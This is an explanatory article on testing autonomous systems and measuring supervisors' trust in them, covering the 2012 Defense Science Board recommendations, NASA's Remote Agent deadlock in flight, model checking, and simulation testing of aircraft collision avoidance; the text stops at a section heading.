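# Testing autonomous systems whose behaviour cannot be fully listed in advance, and measuring whether their supervisors can trust them

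## Why ordinary testing falls short for autonomous systems

Test and evaluation means running a system under chosen conditions and judging from the results whether it is fit for use. Developmental testing takes place during design, to find faults and check the system against its specifications. In operational testing, typical users operate the system in realistic conditions to see whether it does its job. The usual methods suit machines whose correct behaviour an engineer can write down in advance.

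An autonomous system chooses its own actions, within limits, in situations its designers did not script. Examples include driverless taxis, spacecraft that plan their own activities, and language-model agents that carry out tasks on a computer. Most such systems have a supervisor, a person who gives the system its task, watches it and can intervene. The supervisor has to decide when to leave the system alone, and tests that measure only the system are of limited help in making that decision.

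### The 2012 task force

In 2012, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice, gave the Department of Defense an early and much-cited account of the problem. The task force's two chairs presented its recommendations in a June briefing, *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems* (Murphy and Shields, 2012), which called for new techniques of developmental and operational testing and listed five matters for them to address. The full report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (Defense Science Board, 2012), followed in July. It includes the list twice, in the executive summary and in the chapter on acquisition, with different wording each time.

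| Matter | Murphy and Shields, briefing | Defense Science Board, executive summary | Defense Science Board, acquisition chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions and responses | Cope with the difficulty of enumerating all conditions and non-deterministic responses | Find ways to define test cases and expected results despite the difficulty of enumeration | Cope with the difficulty of defining test cases and expected results when responses are not deterministic |
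| Reasons for decisions | Users often cannot see the basis of a decision | Build interfaces that make the basis more apparent | Develop approaches that make the basis more apparent |
| Trust | Measure trust that the system will interact with its supervisor as intended | Confirm that the system will perform or interact as intended; measure the user's trust | Measure trust that the system will interact with its supervisor as intended |
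| People in the test | Include direct and indirect users, such as supervisors and higher command | Include direct and indirect users at all levels of command, as appropriate | Create and characterise realistic test environments (no mention of users) |
| Simulation | Use robust simulation | Use robust simulation to create meaningful test environments | Use robust simulation to create meaningful test environments |

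The executive summary is the most careful of the three versions. It separates confirming what the system does from measuring what the user believes about it, two tasks that the briefing conflates. It also includes indirect users, whom the acquisition chapter omits. The summary recommends a new research programme, while the chapter recommends only a review of existing ones.

According to the Defense Science Board, no uncrewed autonomous system had formally completed operational testing before it was fielded. The military had put prototypes into service early because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and troops often first learned to use them in combat.

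### The scripted test

The task force wrote that traditional test programmes perform a test repeatedly, measure the response and compare it with a documented specification. For example, an engineer might fire a rocket motor ten times and check each thrust measurement against the required value. This works well when someone can state the correct result beforehand and a few test conditions can represent the rest.

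The task force wanted testers to ask instead whether the system met its mission goals, and to let it change its plan in ways nobody could specify in advance. US test ranges worked very differently at the time. Range safety staff confined an uncrewed vehicle to an area drawn around its scripted path. If the vehicle left the path, they often aborted the test, and in many cases the range's termination system damaged or destroyed the vehicle. An aircraft could have its test aborted for turning to avoid a storm, even though autonomy is meant to allow such decisions. Ranges had a more flexible method for long-range missiles, in which analysts use a model of how the missile can fail to estimate the danger to people and property. But nobody could yet model an autonomous system's behaviour well enough to use this method.

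Developers don't test ordinary software exhaustively either, so incomplete testing is not unique to autonomous systems. They use checklists and verification steps, which raise confidence without covering every state. In the Department of Defense's *Technology Investment Strategy 2015‐2018* (2015), a Pentagon working group on test methods called it a misguided assumption that existing software had been exhaustively tested and had no defects.

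Human operators used to make up for gaps in testing. The group wrote that certifiers often assumed an operator could compensate when a machine met something its designers had not foreseen. Haugh, Sparrow and Tate (2018), in *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems*, likewise observed that testers had relied on operators' training and common sense for many kinds of safety. Autonomous software takes over many of the operator's routine decisions, so there may be nobody to handle a problem that the tests missed and an alert pilot would once have caught.

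### Why nobody can list the conditions

A condition is a combination of settings for all the factors that may affect the system, such as the weather, the traffic, the quality of the satellite signal, and whether a sensor has failed. If there are 20 factors with only 4 settings each, there are 4²⁰ distinct conditions, or about 1.1 trillion. At one test a second, trying each condition once would take roughly 35,000 years. Adding one more factor with 4 settings would increase that to about 140,000 years.

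One second per condition is also optimistic. In the experiments in *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025), scenarios run in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, averaged about 13 minutes each. At that pace, testing the 1.1 trillion conditions would take about 27 million years.

Computing power helps less than it seems to, because conditions change during a mission. A million simulators, each finishing a test every second, would get through the whole list in 13 days, but the list covers only a single moment. If the conditions can change freely at ten points during a run, there are 4²⁰⁰ possible runs, a number with 121 digits. The Department of Defense working group called this growth "state-space explosion" and noted that an autonomous system's decisions can depend on what has happened before, so testers face many situations over time. Other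 people and machines in the scene also react to what the system does, which multiplies the sequences further.

Four settings per factor is itself a simplification, since wind speed and the angle of the sun vary continuously. The list also contains only the twenty factors that somebody thought of, and more computing power will not add any that were missed.

Testers therefore sample, and they use coverage to describe how much of the space of possible conditions their tests have reached. A coverage figure means very little unless the measure behind it is stated. A million different tests would cover less than 0.0001% of the 1.1 trillion conditions, but the same tests could score 100% if coverage were measured as the share of single settings that appear in at least one test.

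### Why the same test can give different results

Listing every condition to test is even more impractical when a system is non-deterministic, because one test per condition is not enough. Such a system gives different responses to what the tester regards as the same situation. Some of this variation comes from the system itself, and some comes from differences between situations that the tester failed to notice.

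Some algorithms make random choices by design. One of the two systems in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) was an elevator dispatcher that searches for good assignments with a genetic algorithm, which randomly changes candidate solutions and keeps the better ones. Although the simulated building was fully deterministic, the dispatcher could make different decisions for the same pattern of passengers on different runs. A tester can often remove this variation by fixing the seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices. This makes a fault easier to reproduce, but it tests only one of the many sequences of random choices that the system will make in service.

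Timing is a less obvious reason why the same test can give different results. When several parts of a program run at once, small delays can change which part finishes first, and a different order can lead to a different action. This also happens in simulators. Many driving simulators run on game engines, which, according to *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021), are seldom deterministic because their makers optimise them for performance and player experience. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) summarises an experiment by Osikowicz and colleagues, who found that a third of the driving scenarios they ran in the CARLA simulator were potentially flaky, meaning that the result could change although nobody had changed the test. They attributed this to unintended causes in the simulator, such as bugs and the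 rendering engine. A tester could mistake such a result for a fault in the car.

Differences in the surroundings can also go unmeasured. Two flights through "light wind" meet different gusts, and sensor noise never repeats exactly. Simulators can have the same problem, even though their users choose the settings. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* points out that the CARLA simulator does not record how many pedestrians and vehicles it succeeded in placing in a scene. Two runs with identical settings may therefore contain different traffic without the tester knowing. Better records would show that part of this apparent randomness comes from ordinary differences between conditions.

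Learning between tests raises a different problem, because a system that adjusts itself after each run is a different system in the next test. Repeated runs can show how often each response occurs if responses vary only through random choices and timing, but a system that learns has no fixed rate to estimate. Conventional testing assesses the system as it is now. Haugh and colleagues concluded that testers of learning systems would also need to predict what the system might become, and to repeat old tests at intervals.

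Another weakness of the simulation that the task force recommended is that results can depend on the simulator, which repeated runs in one simulator will not reveal. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes a lane-keeping program that drove the same road in three simulators. It failed the test in Donkey and BeamNG but passed in Udacity. In earlier comparisons, too, one simulator usually could not reproduce the failures found in another. A simulated failure is a good reason to investigate, but a pass is weaker evidence, at least until it is repeated in a second simulator or on a real road.

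### Deciding what counts as correct

The car reached its destination in all three of those simulators, so a tester who checked only whether it had arrived would have recorded three passes. The rule or person that decides whether an observed behaviour was correct is called a test oracle, and choosing one is itself a serious difficulty.

In a scripted test, the specification serves as the oracle, which defines the expected result. For an autonomous system, there may be no single correct response to specify. An uncrewed boat that meets two fishing vessels in a narrow channel may slow down, turn or wait, and a good sailor might defend any of the three, so testers cannot write down one expected result. The task force was referring to this difficulty when it wrote about defining test cases and expected results.

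Testers can instead set limits on the outcome, such as no collision, no approach closer than 200 metres and arrival within the hour. A computer can check these limits easily, but a boat that never detected the second vessel and missed it by luck would pass. For this reason, the task force wanted testers to gather enough data to validate the system's decisions as well as the result. Haugh and colleagues went further and argued that testers must measure the software's internal states. Without these measurements, it is hard to tell whether an error began in how the system perceived the scene, reasoned about it or selected an action.

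Experts can judge recordings of a run, but they are slow and they disagree. Metamorphic testing compares runs with each other, so the tester does not need to know the right answer. For example, if the tester mirrors the channel from left to right, the boat's manoeuvre should be mirrored too, provided the traffic rules treat both sides alike. A mismatch suggests a fault, but a match is weaker evidence that the boat is right, because it could make the same mistake in both runs.

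Non-determinism complicates all of these oracles. If the boat keeps its distance in 19 runs out of 20, neither "pass" nor "fail" describes the result, so the requirement has to be a rate.

### What a clean record supports

Statistics can turn a number of test runs into a statement about such a rate, and the simplest case is a system that has not failed at all. Let *p* be its true probability of failure on any one run. The probability that it completes *n* independent runs without a failure is

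(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The tester wants the largest *p* that is still plausible after a clean record. By convention this is the value at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is nearly equal to −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

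After 300 runs without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the system's failure rate is below about 1%. A system that fails on average once in a hundred runs would have a 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, chance of completing all 300 without a failure, and a system that fails more often would have a smaller chance. The 95% describes how reliable the method is, not the probability that this particular system's failure rate is below 1%. That probability would also depend on what the tester had reason to believe before the test. A single failure in the 300 runs would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

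Drug researchers know this result as the rule of three and use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975.

Lowering the bound to one failure in a thousand runs takes 3,000 runs without a failure, and lowering it to one in a million takes 3 million. If the requirement were one failure in a billion hours, testers would need 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of operation. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical testing could not establish the reliability of life-critical software because the testing would take far too long. They also found that reliability growth models, which project future reliability from the failures that developers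 find and fix, still required too much testing. Their argument covers conventional software as much as autonomous software.

Even the modest claim of "under 1%" rests on assumptions that are easy to break, including that the runs are independent. If a deterministic system repeats one scenario 300 times, the tester has made only one observation, so *n* is 1.

The runs must also come from the conditions of real use, in their real proportions. Suppose a delivery robot fails every time it rains, it rains on 5% of its working trips, and the tester goes out only on dry days. After 300 clean runs, the formula gives a limit of 1% on the failure rate, but that limit is valid only for dry days, and the robot will fail on at least 5% of its working trips. This brings back the problem of listing conditions, because a tester who does not know the conditions of use in advance cannot sample from them.

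The system has to stay the same throughout. Strictly speaking, a software update resets the count to zero unless the developer can show that the change did not affect the relevant behaviour, and a system that learns between runs never builds up a count in the ordinary sense. Finally, somebody has to notice the failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical reviewers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harm when a trial found none. For autonomous systems, the equivalent is to ask how well the oracle, which decides whether a run passed, detects failures.

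### Trust and the people around the system

A record of runs without failures is evidence of trustworthiness, which is the system's actual tendency to act as intended, whether or not anyone believes it will. Trust is a person's belief that the system will act as intended, together with a willingness to depend on it. Reliance is what the person then does, which may be to accept the system's actions, check them, override them or switch the system off. A supervisor may trust a system and still check its actions because the rules require it, so reliance is an imperfect guide to belief.

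A supervisor's trust is calibrated when it is high where the system is trustworthy and low where it is not. A supervisor who trusts the system too little redoes work it has done well, and one who trusts it too much fails to step in when it goes wrong.

The task force worried mostly about too little trust, which its chairs named as one of the barriers to wider use. They recommended training that would "explicitly build trust in autonomous systems". That aim is questionable as stated, because training can raise operators' trust without changing the machine, which makes matters worse if the machine does not deserve it. The recommendation for interfaces that show the basis of a decision is sounder, because they can help supervisors correct too much trust as well as too little.

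The Department of Defense working group wrote that certification had, in principle, removed the need for trust by testing a system in every situation it might meet. When testers can no longer do that, someone has to rely on the system with only partial evidence, and safety then depends partly on that person's judgement. Haugh and colleagues therefore listed measuring trust among ten recurring challenges for testers. They cautioned that people's attitudes to a machine have several dimensions, which a simple question about trust or a short questionnaire is unlikely to capture fully.

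It also matters whose trust the testers measure. Direct users operate or supervise the system, while indirect users command it, rely on it or work alongside it without operating it. With an autonomous supply truck, the soldier at the console is a direct user. The commander who has planned an attack around the delivery and the driver of the next vehicle in the convoy are indirect users. The commander may never see the truck's display and may know of its limits only by hearsay. A trial with just the console operator would miss any errors caused by the commander's false assumptions.

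A bystander encounters the system without using it, like a pedestrian who crosses in front of the truck. Bystanders have no training, no display and usually no choice about the encounter. The task force did not recommend any tests involving them, such as whether a pedestrian can tell what the truck is about to do. Its discussion of test ranges mentions the general public only as people whom range staff must protect during a test.

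In 2015, workshop participants turned the task force's recommendations into eight challenge areas for testers, and the Pentagon has since issued its own guidebooks and rules. Progress was slower on the question that had prompted the work, which was how the Pentagon would certify the safety and performance of autonomous systems. In *Trustworthy Autonomy*, Porter, Bieber and colleagues reviewed the decade's defence studies, including the 2012 report, and judged that those studies had "only partially touched on" this question.

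## NASA's Remote Agent: a spacecraft planner that deadlocked in flight

NASA met these difficulties in May 1999, thirteen years before the Defense Science Board's report, when it let a program called the Remote Agent run the Deep Space 1 spacecraft for parts of one week. NASA had launched the probe in October 1998 to test twelve new technologies, including an ion engine. Ground controllers normally send a probe a list of timed commands. They gave the Remote Agent goals instead, such as running the engine for at most 12 hours, and the program worked out the commands itself.

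The Remote Agent had three main parts. The planner turned goals into a schedule of activities, using a model of the spacecraft with rules such as "the camera must point at an asteroid while photographing it". The executive carried out the schedule by breaking each activity into commands, and ran many tasks at once. The fault-diagnosis program, Livingstone, compared sensor readings with a model of the hardware to work out which component had failed and how to recover. If the executive could not rescue a plan, it put the spacecraft into a safe idle state and requested a new plan.

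Nobody on the ground could check a plan before the executive began to carry it out. According to *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* (Smith, Feather and Muscettola, 2000), the tests therefore had to show in advance that the planner would not endanger the spacecraft by producing an incorrect plan or no plan at all.

### Choosing the planner's tests

The planner had billions of possible inputs and outputs, but the most realistic test equipment used spare flight hardware, ran in real time and was in heavy demand from the rest of the mission. Bernard, Dorais and colleagues (2000) report in *Remote Agent Experiment* that they could run only ten tests in four weeks on one such testbed. They ran most tests on cheaper computers with simple simulators, some of them up to 35 times faster than real time, and kept the realistic equipment for the expected mission and for safety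 checks. This worked well for the planner, whose results hardly depended on the timing of other software, but less well for the executive.

Smith and his co-authors described the planner's input with 20 parameters, including the start time, the state of the camera, the time the spacecraft needed to turn and the seed for the planner's random choices. Several parameters had an infinite or very large range, so a test engineer picked a few values for each, mostly by intuition. These values could still combine in about 30 billion ways, although some combinations could never occur in practice.

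The testers reduced this number to 126 with an "all-pairs" method, in which every pair of selected values for any two parameters appears together in at least one case. But each case differed from the others in many settings, which made it hard to tell why one had failed. The testers therefore added 119 cases that each changed a single value in an input known to work, and 22 more for the planner's connections to other software. These add up to 267 cases, although the paper's text gives the total as 289.

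Smith and colleagues count 193 bugs. The tests that changed one value at a time found 104, and the all-pairs tests found 25 more. The other 64 turned up in the interface tests or by chance during development. Together, the one-value and all-pairs tests found 88% of the known bugs that led to a wrong plan or no plan, but only half of those in the planner's search engine and interfaces. These percentages overstate the method's success, because the total leaves out any bug that nobody found.

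Some of the gaps in the testing are known. One bug appeared only with particular combinations of three values: the engine's start-up time, the time until the next photography session and the length of a turn. All-pairs testing does not reliably find such bugs, and the developers found this one by luck. The testers had also assumed that turns took at most 20 minutes, but real turns could take more than an hour.

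The planner also sometimes ran out of time after a late change to the mission. In March 1999, the project's managers set new limits on the use of the engine and camera, so the team compressed a six-day scenario into two days. With less spare time between activities, the planner had to undo its choices and try again more often. Smith and colleagues write in one place that the new scenario exposed no new bugs, but in another that it caused the planner to fail to produce a plan in new cases. Bernard and colleagues also describe such failures.

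It was too late to redo all the tests, so the team concentrated on when the planner might have to produce a replacement plan. The plan could start at any of the 172,800 seconds in a two-day period. The testers used their knowledge of the planner's model to identify 25 times at which the plan's structure would change, and ran 88 cases at, near or between those times. They found two more bugs and estimated that the planner would fail to find a plan at about 0.5% of start times. They prepared a procedure for continuing the experiment if this happened.

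### Deciding whether a plan was correct

Many plans can meet the same goals, so the testers had no single expected plan to compare with the planner's output. They used two automatic oracles instead. One checked only whether the planner had produced a plan within the time limit. The other checked whether the plan met a list of requirements.

The testers wrote a separate, smaller set of requirements instead of using the planner's own model as that list. The planner built its plans from the model, so a wrong rule in the model would produce a wrong plan that still agreed with it. Spacecraft engineers reviewed the requirements in English. The testers also expressed them in first-order logic, a formal language for statements about "every" and "some", so that a program could check them. For example, a requirement might be that every period in which the camera photographs an asteroid falls entirely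 within some period of pointing at that asteroid.

The second oracle also compared each plan with the planner's model, but it did so to check whether the search engine had broken any of the model's rules.

This approach still depended on people. The engineers could overlook a missing requirement, or the English wording of a requirement could differ from its logical form. The oracles also gave no reason for a failure. The analyst could examine an incorrect plan, but when there was no plan, the analyst had to read through a record of the planner's search. One round of testing took 5.6 weeks of work, of which running the tests and the oracles took 0.1 weeks. More than half the time went on updating and debugging the test cases and tools, largely because other developers kept changing the planner's inputs.

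The planner made no errors in flight, but the testers did not treat this as proof that their method was adequate. They had no objective measure of the planner's reliability and knew of no coverage measure designed for planners. They proposed counting how many of the model's rules a set of tests exercised, or planting faults to see how many the tests would catch. They also did not establish how many of the remaining bugs appeared only when three or more particular values occurred together.

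### How two processes can wait for ever

The fault that stopped the Remote Agent was in the executive and depended on timing. A simplified version needs only two processes, A and B, which run at the same time and exchange messages.

Process A checks whether a message has arrived. If one has, A answers it. Otherwise, A goes to sleep, which means it stops running until a signal wakes it. Process B sends one message, with a signal to wake A if it is asleep, and then waits for the answer. In this example, B sends the message and starts waiting in a single step that nothing can interrupt.

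These steps can occur in three orders:

- B sends its message before A checks. A finds the message and answers.
- A checks, finds nothing and goes to sleep, and then B sends its message. The signal wakes A, which answers.
- A checks and finds nothing, B sends its message, and then A goes to sleep. The signal came while A was still awake, so it had no effect.

In the third case, A sleeps until it receives a signal that B has already sent, while B waits for an answer that A will never send. This is a deadlock, in which each process waits for something that only the other can provide. Programmers can prevent it by placing A's check and the step that puts it to sleep in a "critical section", which no other process can interrupt, so that the third order cannot occur.

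Ordinary testing is a poor way to find such an error. Suppose the gap between A's check and its sleep lasts ten microseconds, and B sends its message at a random moment in a one-second cycle. The message will fall in the gap and cause the deadlock about once in 100,000 cycles. A tester cannot reproduce the error by fixing the random seed, because the order of events depends on the operating system and on whatever else the computer is doing. For the same reason, the error may occur at a different rate on a ground computer than in space.

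### Checking every order of steps

Model checking avoids this dependence on luck. An engineer writes a simplified version of the program, called a model, and a tool called a model checker works through every order in which its steps can occur. The checker does this by listing states. A state records how far each process has got and the values of any variables they use. The example above has eight:

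| State | Process A | Process B | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About to check | Has not sent | A checks (state 2) or B sends (state 3) |
| 2 | Found nothing, about to sleep | Has not sent | A sleeps (state 4) or B sends (state 5) |
| 3 | About to check | Waiting for an answer | A checks and finds the message (state 6) |
| 4 | Asleep | Has not sent | B sends and wakes A (state 6) |
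| 5 | Found nothing, about to sleep | Waiting for an answer | A sleeps (state 7) |
| 6 | About to answer | Waiting for an answer | A answers (state 8) |
| 7 | Asleep | Waiting for an answer | Nothing: deadlock |
| 8 | Has answered | Has its answer | Nothing: finished |

The checker starts at state 1 and follows each possible step to a new state. It does the same from each new state, skipping any it has already visited. When it reaches state 7, no step is possible although the processes have not finished. It then prints the path that led there, through states 1, 2, 5 and 7, which shows the programmer how the error happens.

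Both safe orders pass through state 6, but the checker needs to examine what follows that state only once. This saves a lot of work in larger programs. Two processes with ten steps each can run in 184,756 orders, but there are only 121 combinations of how far each has got. Variables add more states, and too many states can still make the search impractical.

A model checker treats rare and common orders of events alike, so it doesn't estimate how often an error will occur. Engineers working on aircraft collision avoidance get such estimates from simulations based on probability models.

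### The errors found before launch

A group at NASA's Ames Research Center tried this method on the executive in April and May 1997, two years before the flight. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes how they used a model checker called SPIN on the part of the executive that kept tasks from interfering with each other. If one task needed the camera on and another needed it off, the first to claim the camera put a lock on it. A background program checked for conflicts between these locks and the actual state of the spacecraft.

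The group reduced about 3,000 lines of the program to a 500-line model with only a few tasks. They then used SPIN to check two requirements. A task had to release all its locks before it ended, and if a locked condition stopped being true, every task that depended on it had to stop.

Havelund and colleagues found five errors. In their summary they call all five concurrency errors, meaning faults in how simultaneous processes interact, but in their detailed account they classify only four that way. The fifth was a harmless inefficiency that made some code run twice. One of the four could stop a task just before it released a lock, leaving the lock in place permanently. Another was in the background program, which checked for new events and then went to sleep. If an event arrived between checking and sleeping, the program missed it. The group recommended putting a critical section around those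 two steps.

The Remote Agent's programmers said that testing would probably not have found these errors. Most of the effort went into writing the model, which took about 12 person-weeks. SPIN then took at most 20 seconds to search up to 200,000 states.

### The deadlock and the decision to continue

The Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 on the morning of 17 May 1999. The planner soon alarmed its developers because it was undoing many more choices than it had in a rehearsal the day before, but it still produced a correct plan. The developers later found that the spacecraft and the ground equipment had different files of asteroid targets, so the planner had been solving a slightly different problem. Bernard and colleagues admitted that their discomfort resembled the objections of people who distrusted autonomy.

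At about 7:00 on Tuesday morning, the controllers saw that the Remote Agent had not switched off the ion engine when it should have. The executive had stopped carrying out the plan, although the spacecraft was healthy. The team could still send the executive simple commands, and used them to collect information before ending the run. By late afternoon they had traced the failure to two processes in the executive that were each waiting for the other. A process had checked for an event and then gone to sleep with no critical section around the two steps, just as in the background program two years earlier.

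This error had not appeared in more than 300 hours of system testing on the ground. The programmers wrote that part of the executive after the 1997 group had finished, so the group had no chance to find the error. Havelund and colleagues add that they had set out to evaluate the method and lacked the resources to check the whole executive. In the slides *Model Checking for Autonomy Software*, Pecheur, a member of the group, answers the question of whether verification could have found the bug with "V&V found it... two years ago!" This gives verification too much credit, because the group had found the same kind of error in different code, and their warning did not stop programmers from making it again.

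The Remote Agent's team quickly wrote a fix, but the mission's managers refused to install it because it had not been tested enough. They agreed instead to another run with the faulty program. The team designed a new six-hour scenario to cover the 30% of objectives that the first run had not reached, and tested it overnight. The scenario ran on Friday 21 May.

*Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* reports that the managers thought a second deadlock very unlikely, based on experience with the ground equipment. That experience was weaker evidence than it sounds, because by the rule of three, 300 hours without a deadlock is compatible with a rate of up to one per 100 hours, or about a 6% chance in a six-hour run. That figure assumes that timing in space matched timing on the ground, yet the first flight had deadlocked within about 20 hours. At one deadlock every 20 hours, the chance in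 six hours would be about one in four, although a single event is a poor basis for an estimate.

A better reason to continue was that another deadlock would have limited consequences. The first had not harmed the spacecraft, and the team prepared a procedure for meeting most of the remaining objectives if the program deadlocked again. Ground controllers or the spacecraft's own protection software could also shut down the Remote Agent with a single command. The managers knew much less about what a hasty fix might do. The project had become steadily more cautious about changes for the same reason. From January 1999, a board of senior team members voted on each proposed change to the program, and it rejected 18 of 66, including six of the last ten.

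The managers' approval of the new scenario was evidence of their confidence in the Remote Agent, as Nayak and colleagues took it to be, but it was at least as much evidence that the managers were confident they could switch it off.

A separate fault occurred in Friday's run when a message about the state of the engine never reached the Remote Agent, so its information about the engine was wrong. This was harmless, and the run completed the remaining objectives. Bernard and colleagues write that they had known the program was vulnerable to lost messages but had considered the problem outside the scope of the experiment. A model checker would not find this fault, however thorough its search, if its model assumed that every message arrives.

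### The second search for the cause

While the flight team was preparing for Friday's run, the Ames group offered to help. The flight team had already found the error, but it challenged the group to see how long formal methods would take to find it. The flight team gave the group the executive's source code without saying where the fault was. The group knew only that the problem involved communication between a planner process and an executive process.

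They split into two teams and gave themselves the weekend to finish. One team read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. The other received those lines on Saturday, without being told where the suspected error was, and had a model written in Java ready on Sunday morning. Their new tool, Java PathFinder, translated the model into a form that SPIN could check, and SPIN found the deadlock that had occurred in flight.

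This was much faster than the first effort, mainly because the group had a small piece of code and one question to answer. The experiment is less convincing as a test of whether a model checker could have found the bug unaided, because people found the suspicious code and SPIN then showed that it could deadlock. Members of both teams recognised the pattern from 1997, and Havelund and colleagues acknowledge that this greatly narrowed the search.

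Both efforts checked simplified models, translated by hand from parts of the program, rather than the program that flew. No one proved that the simplifications preserved every error. For instance, the executive's event counters could grow without limit, which would have created an endless number of states, so the second model reset its counter to zero after every third event. If exactly three events occurred between two checks, the model's counter would look unchanged, while the real one would have changed. Such a difference can produce a false alarm, and other simplifications can hide a real error. All the errors that SPIN found in the 1997 model existed in the real code, but this doesn't show whether the model left out others. The group later built a tool that made some of these simplifications automatically and proved them sound.

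Bernard and colleagues concluded that developers should use formal methods on the parts of an autonomous system that stay the same between missions, such as the executive's core, which would spread the cost over several missions. Their own tests had concentrated on the spacecraft models, and they had expected those tests to exercise the underlying programs as well.

### Proofs written by AI

Language models have since made formal verification much less work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. A separate program checked the proofs. The proofs apply to the compiled code that a processor runs, so nobody had to write a simplified version of each library by hand.

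The proofs still depend on a model of the computer and on the property that someone chose to prove. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they cover inputs under 64 megabytes in a modelled processor and operating system, and show that the test programs exit without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. A planner could exit normally and still produce a plan that points the camera in the wrong direction. Anthropic proved this property only for single-threaded programs, which carry out one sequence of steps at a time, so the Remote Agent's deadlock could not occur in them. Researchers can also prove properties of concurrent software, but they have to account for the possible orders of its steps.

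Errors can also remain in software that a proof assumes is correct. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, describes testing a verified version of zlib, a data-compression library, with large numbers of generated inputs. The tests exposed a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting software on which the verified program ran.

Someone must also state what the software is supposed to do. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested language models on 21 known bugs that broke a program's implicit rules. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 found 11 of the bugs when it reviewed only the source code and 20 when it was also told the rule. When it wrote informal proofs of correctness, the rule raised its score from 8 to all 21. A newer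 model, Mythos 5.2, found 15 by reviewing the code without the rule, so models are getting better at inferring what a program should do, but they can infer only what the code and its surroundings reveal. If a rule in the Remote Agent planner's model had been wrong, testers would still have needed a separate statement of what the spacecraft required.

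## Aircraft collision avoidance: searching simulations for the likeliest failures

Airliners now carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft and tells the pilot to climb or descend if a collision looks likely within the next minute. The United States made such equipment compulsory on large aircraft after mid-air collisions over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986. The successor to TCAS is the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), and ACAS Xa is the version for airliners.

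Both systems issue "resolution advisories", such as an instruction to descend at 1,500 feet per minute, usually 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. The pilot flies the manoeuvre. If both aircraft carry the equipment, the units exchange messages to avoid sending both aircraft the same way.

TCAS chooses its advisories with a large set of if-then rules. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains that changing one rule could affect the collision risk and the number of alerts in ways that were hard to predict. The designers of ACAS X wrote a probability model of how aircraft and pilots behave, and assigned penalties to outcomes such as a near-collision or a reversed advisory. A computer then worked out the best advisory for each situation and stored the answers in large tables. Nobody wrote rules for particular situations, so testers have to run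 the tables to find out what they do.

Test flights cannot supply enough evidence that a new collision avoidance system is safe. Katz and colleagues put the present rate at about one mid-air collision per 650 million hours of jet transport. By the rule of three, showing that a new system does no worse would take 1.95 billion hours without a collision, or about 26 years of the world's jet traffic. Testers therefore sampled conditions from a probability model of air traffic, simulated them, and counted near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft are within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other at the same time.

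### Building encounters from radar records

An encounter model describes how often each kind of close approach occurs, so that a computer can generate new ones in realistic proportions. Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008), in *Correlated Encounter Model for Cooperative Aircraft in the National Airspace System*, built one from nine months of data from more than 120 American radars. They searched the records for pairs of aircraft that had lost their normal separation and were on paths with a significant risk of collision, then removed formation flights and parallel landings. This left 411,867 encounters, most of them harmless, at a rate of about one for every 48 flight hours.

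Sixteen variables describe each encounter, including altitude, speed, turn rate and the distance between the aircraft at their closest point. Drawing each variable separately would produce unrealistic traffic, such as aircraft that climb steeply and turn hard at the same time. Kochenderfer and colleagues therefore used a Bayesian network, which sets the probabilities of each variable's values based on the values of certain others. The computer might first draw an altitude band and then a type of airspace, using probabilities that depend on the band. Between 1,000 and 3,000 feet, 11% of the recorded encounters were in the airspace around the busiest airports, compared with 3% between 10,000 and 18,000 feet.

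Another network moves the encounter forward one second at a time. An aircraft flying roughly level in the lowest band has a 99.7% chance of still being roughly level a second later, and otherwise starts to climb or descend. Fifty steps produce two flight paths. The simulator then adds the collision avoidance system to show how it changes them.

Kochenderfer and colleagues checked the model against features they had not built into it. The aircraft crossed in altitude in 12.5% of the encounters recorded by radar and 11.4% of 10,000 generated ones. The match was poorer for encounters in which the aircraft approach each other very slowly, where TCAS is known to be less effective. These made up 0.34% of the recorded encounters and 0.56% of the generated ones. An error of that size hardly affects an average over all traffic, but it matters more when the purpose is to find rare failures and rank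 them by likelihood.

The radar data have other limits. Almost all the aircraft had pilots on board, so the model may not suit drones. Some pilots had probably already changed course because of TCAS, and the researchers could not tell which. The model also covers only two aircraft at a time, but MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) found in archived radar data that encounters with several aircraft were more frequent than expected.

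### Why random runs are wasteful

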